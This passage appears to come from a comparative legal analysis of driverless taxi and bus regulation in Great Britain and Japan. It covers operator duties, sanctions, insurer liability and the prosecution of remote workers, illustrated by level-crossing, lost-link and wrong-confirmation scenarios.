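The taxi company still has to be involved. It holds the roll call for the contractor's safety staff and receives a report every day. If an accident or a breakdown interrupts a trip, the contractor contacts the taxi company at the same time as it calls the police or fire service, and the contractor and taxi company decide together how to get the passengers to their destination. A permit holder could in principle serve several taxi companies from one control room and benefit from a larger team. But its staff would then have to follow several manuals, and after a storm they might have to deal with several companies at once.

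The working group also considered a staffing ratio for a different job, that of operation manager. Each taxi office must have operation managers, who oversee drivers' fitness for work and the safety of the fleet. The existing rule requires one manager for up to 39 vehicles and another for every 40 after that, so an office with 100 taxis needs three. The group expected driverless taxis to reduce managers' work, but how much would depend on the system. It therefore decided that, for the time being, officials should set the number case by case when a company applies. This loosens the rule for managers but does not necessarily mean that officials will accept fewer supervisors, who have to act when a vehicle stops.

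New vehicle designs could reduce the number of vehicles one person can watch. *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that on 19 November 2026 the transport ministry began consulting on standards for vehicles without a driver's seat, with comments due by 19 December. The draft creates a category for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h unless the ADS is driving. If the ADS fails, whoever comes to move the vehicle can cover at most 100 metres a minute. Clearing a 500-metre street would take at least five minutes after that person arrived, and the supervisor might be busy with the vehicle throughout.

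## Three failures under both regimes: who must act and who is answerable

A driverless vehicle may stop on a level crossing with a passenger aboard, lose its video link while moving, or injure a cyclist after a remote assistant has wrongly confirmed its path. The person who must then act within seconds or minutes is often not the one who may later have to pay compensation or face punishment.

### What British officials can do to a company

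Most of the sanctions are in Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, none of which was in force in mid-June 2026. Officials have fewer powers over pilot schemes.

| Measure | Who faces it | Position for pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, redress and monetary penalty notices | ASDE or licensed operator | Await commencement |
| Suspension or withdrawal of a vehicle's authorisation | ASDE | Awaits commencement |
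| Loss of the operator licence | Licensed operator | Awaits commencement and regulations |
| Offences of misleading regulators | Companies and some individuals | Await commencement |
| Suspension or withdrawal of a passenger permit | Permit holder | Applies now |
| Liability under section 2 of the 2018 Act | Insurer | Applies now to listed vehicles |

The minister will be able to issue a compliance notice to an ASDE or operator that breaks a requirement, ordering it to take steps to make another breach less likely, such as retraining its assistants. A redress notice is for breaches that have cost road users money or caused them "inconvenience or annoyance". It can require the company to put things right or pay compensation, which the person owed it can recover as a debt. Regulations will cap monetary penalties, perhaps based on turnover, and the minister can add a daily sum while a breach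 continues. A company can respond before the minister issues any of these notices and can appeal to a tribunal afterwards.

The ASDE can also receive all three for a traffic infraction by its vehicle, even if the ASDE itself has broken no requirement. The exception is an infraction "wholly caused" by a licensed operator's failure to comply with its own requirements.

Suspending an authorisation is more drastic, and in urgent cases the minister can do it first and hear the company's objections later. Section 53 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. A suspended feature no longer counts as authorised, so a company that kept its fleet running would risk prosecution. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the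 vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone.

For pilots, Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, promised Parliament that the safety of passenger services would be independently "assessed, monitored and enforced". But section 84, which allows civil penalties on permit holders, was not in force when the permits became available. Officials can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit, or revoke the special order that exempts the vehicle from rules written for drivers. They cannot fine a company under the permit scheme for a minor breach, and the nearest substitute is to vary the permit, for example by cutting the hours the service may run.

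### Misleading the regulator

The 2024 Act punishes companies more severely for hiding a danger than for most other failures. Under section 24, an ASDE, an operator or an applicant for either role commits an offence if it gives the minister false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety information it has a duty to provide. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, though a company can only be fined.

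Section 25 adds a more serious offence, which raises the maximum sentence to 14 years. For example, an operator might report one wrong confirmation in 5,000 when its own records show one in 200. If a vehicle then seriously injures a cyclist after a wrong confirmation, the offence applies because the true figure would have indicated a higher risk of that kind of incident. The prosecution does not have to show that the minister would have stopped the service.

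Regulations may require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the section 24 offence, so does that individual, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent it. A senior manager who consents to or connives in the offence also commits it. Under the Act, the nominated individual must consent to the nomination but need not be senior, so the regulations should prevent a company from nominating somebody with little power to correct its figures.

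### Who pays the injured person

Both countries let an injured person claim without first working out which part of the service failed.

In Great Britain, section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the ADS was defective or that anybody was careless. If a cyclist's claim is worth £100,000 and the cyclist was 20% to blame, the insurer pays £80,000. Under section 5, the insurer can then recover what it paid from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the software developer or the company that employed the assistant.

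A vehicle is driving itself under the 2018 Act if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. This should cover a vehicle that follows a path a remote assistant has confirmed. It does not cover one that somebody is steering remotely, so a cyclist hit by that vehicle would have to prove negligence in the usual way. Property claims under section 2 are also capped at the limit for compulsory motor insurance, which damage to a train could easily exceed.

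Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act places liability on whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit. For a driverless bus this is probably the company that runs it. Under Article 3, that company must compensate anyone whom the vehicle kills or injures, including passengers, unless it can prove all of the following:

- the company and the driver took due care;
- the victim or some other third party was at fault;
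- the vehicle had no defect.

The company will rarely manage this after a wrong confirmation, because one of its workers made the mistake. The reference to a driver doesn't suit a driverless vehicle, so a court might instead ask whether the supervisor or the assistant took care. Article 3 covers only death and injury, so the owner of a crushed bicycle or a damaged train would have to rely on general civil law.

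According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa Partners, the Japanese government set up a group in December 2023 to examine social rules for automated vehicles because it saw predictable legal liability as a key issue for putting them into use. In May 2025 a transport ministry working group published an interim summary that considered compensation, certification standards and accident investigation. Despite these reviews, it is still uncertain who is responsible after a robotaxi accident.

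### A stop on a level crossing

A taxi with one passenger breaks down across a railway line. In Japan, once automated operation ends, the supervisor must alert the railway or the police immediately and get the vehicle moved. In Great Britain, the licensed operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to the problem. Regulations will determine the form of that responsibility. An operator running a pilot must follow its incident plan, which must include evacuation if the service carries passengers.

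The Japanese provision on level crossings covers the railway and the vehicle but does not mention the passenger. This omission could matter if a train is close. Suppose a taxi stops on a crossing 40 seconds before a train will arrive. The supervisor takes 10 seconds to see where the taxi is, five to tell the passenger over the intercom to get out and move away, and 45 to contact the railway and have the train warned.

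Speaking to the passenger first gives them 25 seconds to get clear, whereas if the supervisor telephones first, the train arrives before the call is over and the passenger has heard nothing. Speaking first delays the call by only five seconds, so it is better even when the train is further away. The transport ministry's rules on safety staff, who look after passengers in driverless buses and taxis, may fill this gap in the Road Traffic Act. An operator should still write the order of calls into its procedures, or have the vehicle play an evacuation message automatically.

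Who is answerable in Great Britain will depend on why the taxi was on the crossing. If it broke down there without warning and the operator took ten minutes to notice, the operator may have broken a licensing requirement and could receive any of the three notices or lose its licence. If the taxi drove onto the crossing when a queue ahead left it no room to get off, it may have committed a traffic infraction, for which the ASDE answers. If both things happened, both companies may be answerable.

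A redress notice can compensate "users of roads", which includes motorists stuck at the barriers and public bodies with legal functions relating to roads. Passengers on the delayed trains do not seem to qualify, although a blocked level crossing may inconvenience far more passengers than motorists.

In Japan, the public safety commission can act against the permit holder if the supervisor fails in this duty. It can also suspend or revoke a permit even when nobody has broken a rule, if the operation plan no longer meets the permit criteria. For example, the plan might become inadequate if the railway doubled the number of trains and staff could no longer clear the crossing in time.

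### A lost video link

If the control room's screens go blank while a bus is driving normally in Japan, the supervisor must end the operation at once. A supervisor who lets the bus finish its trip breaks the law even if it arrives safely, and the commission can act against the permit holder.

If the stop command does not get through, the supervisor has still done what the law requires, as far as the equipment allows. It would be unfair to blame them for a design that sent both the video and the stop command over the connection that failed. The permit holder chose that design and described it in its plan, so the commission should direct any order at the permit holder's equipment.

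The UK Act has no equivalent duty to stop. An authorised vehicle must be able to drive safely with nobody watching, so losing the remote connection does not make it unsafe. If it completes its trip without incident, there is no traffic infraction for which the ASDE is answerable. The operator would be answerable only if it broke a licensing requirement, such as a limit on how long a vehicle may carry passengers out of contact, but no such limit exists yet. Pilot operators must have fallback procedures for a lost connection, and officials can make these a condition of the special order.

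A British operator has no duty to stop the vehicle when the link goes down, but depending on the regulations, it could still be in breach if a passenger collapses during the outage and the control room learns of it 20 minutes later. Ministers could reasonably accept a gap of a minute or two, since stopping a bus in traffic for every brief loss of signal would create more danger than it prevented.

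### A wrongly confirmed path

A vehicle waits at roadworks and proposes a path round them. The remote assistant confirms the path without noticing a cyclist coming through the cones. The ADS fails to brake in time, and the cyclist breaks a leg.

The ADS is still driving, so in both countries it should have avoided the cyclist whatever the assistant answered. After the collision, the Japanese supervisor must call the fire service, send the on-site responder and report to the police. The British operator must also respond, under its incident plan during a pilot and later under the licensing regulations.

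The minister decides whether the vehicle committed a traffic infraction by comparing it with an imaginary human driver, and must assume that nobody can prove anything about that driver's state of mind. This rules out offences that depend on intention but leaves careless driving, which depends on how well a person drove. For example, if the vehicle fails to detect a cyclist whom a competent driver would have seen, it has probably committed an infraction.

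The ASDE is then answerable for the failure in most cases. The exception applies only if the operator broke a requirement and nothing else contributed. If the operator trained and equipped the assistant as required and the assistant made a mistake, the operator has broken no requirement, so the exception does not apply. If the operator skipped the training but the ADS should also have detected the cyclist, the operator's breach was not the whole cause, and both companies can receive notices. Even when the exception applies, the minister can suspend the vehicle's authorisation, because that power has no such exception.

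This is a sensible default because the ASDE knows how far the ADS relies on confirmations and can redesign it to check them. But the default could leave an operator facing few consequences for a high error rate as long as its training records are in order. A licensing requirement to measure wrong answers and keep them below a set level would deal with this.

In Japan, by contrast, the Kagoshima police say a permit can be suspended or revoked after a crash only if there was a breach of the law behind it or the plan no longer meets the criteria. If the vehicle's behaviour seems to have caused the crash, they consider a breach likely and so favour a provisional suspension. For example, the Road Traffic Act's ban on unnecessary sudden braking applies only to drivers, but the police treat such braking by an automated vehicle as a sign that its ADS no longer meets vehicle safety standards. Running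 a vehicle that fails those standards is itself a breach.

The table sets out the likely results, leaving aside prosecution.

| Failure | Great Britain, once the Act is in force | British pilot now | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a level crossing | Operator must respond to the problem; it may receive notices or lose its licence | Operator follows its incident plan; it may lose its permissions | Supervisor alerts the railway and gets the vehicle moved; permit holder may face an order, suspension or revocation |
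| Lost video link | No duty in the Act to stop; operator answers for any breach of a licensing requirement | Operator follows its fallback procedure; it may lose its permissions | Supervisor ends the operation at once; permit holder answers if this does not happen |
| Wrongly confirmed path | ASDE usually answers for the infraction; insurer pays the cyclist | Officials may act against the company's permissions; insurer pays the cyclist | Permit holder risks suspension; whoever operates the vehicle for their own benefit pays the cyclist |

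### Can a remote worker be prosecuted?

In Great Britain, a user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. This immunity does not cover remote workers, because section 46 of the 2024 Act defines a user-in-charge as someone *in* the vehicle, so the general law determines their liability. The Law Commission's tentative view is that driving offences would not apply to assistants who only give advice, including the person who wrongly confirmed the path, but no court has tested this on a driverless service. Someone who steers the vehicle remotely can commit the same offences as any other driver.

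Careless advice could still amount to manslaughter if somebody died and the negligence was gross, but an ordinary mistake would fall far short of that. Once they are in force, the 2024 Act will add some offences that an assistant could commit personally. Anyone who destroys or alters safety information to keep it from the minister faces up to five years in prison, so an assistant who deletes the recording of a wrong answer would face more serious liability than one who only gave it. Deliberately endangering road users and so causing an authorised vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in England and Wales.

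The minister will be able to require a company to produce a named worker for interview, even one who works abroad and has no other connection with the United Kingdom, which could include an assistant in Michigan. A worker who knows about the notice and refuses, without a reasonable excuse, to attend or answer commits an offence. In return, prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the worker, except in cases about misleading or obstructing regulators. This exchange is good for safety because an assistant can admit to confirming a path without looking properly, and the minister can learn whether tiredness or a poor picture was the reason.

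In Japan, the most likely charge after an injury is professional negligence, which carries up to five years in prison or a fine. The Kagoshima police say permit holders, supervisors and developers might commit it by carelessly causing or overlooking a fault in the ADS. They do not discuss an assistant who gives a wrong answer, but their reasoning seems to extend to anyone whose work requires care. Investigators would also consider the ADS's performance and condition.

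If the remote person's job makes them a driver, the charge would instead be negligent driving, with a maximum of seven years in prison. The distinction between supervising and driving therefore affects how long a worker could be imprisoned.

For breaches that injure nobody, the police notice explains what can happen to the permit but gives no fines or prison terms for individual supervisors or on-site responders. The notice acknowledges that there may be nobody to punish if a programming error sends a bus through a red light, because many ordinary traffic rules punish whoever performed the act that broke the rule, and in automated operation the ADS decides each movement. Somebody who deliberately set up the software wrongly, or who knew of a fault likely to break the rule and did nothing about it, could still be guilty.

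### A vehicle without a driver

One criticism of Japan's 2022 amendment is that its drafters avoided the basic question of who the driver is. On this view, they should have answered it because specified automated operation is still driving in concept. Discussion in Japan dealt little with this question and concentrated on which services to allow. It left for later whether the permit could cover lorry convoys on motorways or privately owned cars.

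The red light example supports the criticism. The amendment divides a driver's other duties among the permit holder, the supervisor and the responder but makes none of them responsible for the driving itself. The police can act against the permit, but the permit holder may be a small local company that bought its software from somebody else. Under the UK Act, each authorised vehicle has an ASDE that answers for the vehicle's infractions and is likely to be a company that can correct the software.

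In Japan's defence, naming a driver would not have solved much. Calling the supervisor the driver would have made that person answerable for movements they neither chose nor had to watch. Calling the permit holder the driver would have been a fiction, since many driving rules, such as those on alcohol and eyesight, concern a human body. It was more practical to ask what each rule is for and give the resulting duty to somebody who can perform it. An injured cyclist can also be compensated without suing a driver, because the operating company has to pay.

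The UK also names no real driver, but uses a hypothetical one to decide whether the vehicle broke a rule and then holds a company answerable. Japan could similarly make a particular company answerable for the ADS's driving without rewriting its permit. This will become more necessary if Japan opens Level 4 to private cars. A family car has no permit holder or supervisor, so under the present arrangement nobody would perform the driver's remaining duties.

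### A named person or a company

Japan gives urgent duties to a named supervisor, while Britain plans to give them to the licensed operator. Naming a person helps in the level crossing case, because the supervisor cannot assume that a colleague is calling the railway. The supervisor may also stay alert because they could have to explain themselves to the police.

However, deterrence works only on what a person can control. In an invented example, assistants in a control room make 20 wrong confirmations in every 10,000, 16 because the night-time picture is too dark and four because of carelessness. If the threat of prosecution halved the careless mistakes, 18 would remain, whereas 12 would remain if better cameras halved the mistakes caused by darkness. Assistants cannot buy the cameras, and the company has less reason to buy them if it can blame the assistants.

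Frightened staff may also make the service worse. An assistant who could go to prison for a wrong "yes" will answer "no" whenever in doubt, leaving vehicles stopped in the road. Staff may also hide near misses that would have revealed the dark picture.

Punishing only the company may not deter a rich one, which may treat fines as a running cost. Penalties linked to turnover would help, as would the threat of losing the licence or permit, which no company can budget for. The UK offences of misleading regulators also put some managers at personal risk of prosecution, and these managers are better placed than an assistant to change how a control room works.

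A regulator can name the person who must act without making that person the main target of punishment. Japan's commissions can already do much of this by acting against the permit when a supervisor fails. British ministers could require operators to record who is on duty for each vehicle, while keeping the penalties for ordinary mistakes with the company. Remote workers would then be prosecuted only for sabotage, destroying evidence, or neglect so serious that better equipment and training would not have prevented it.
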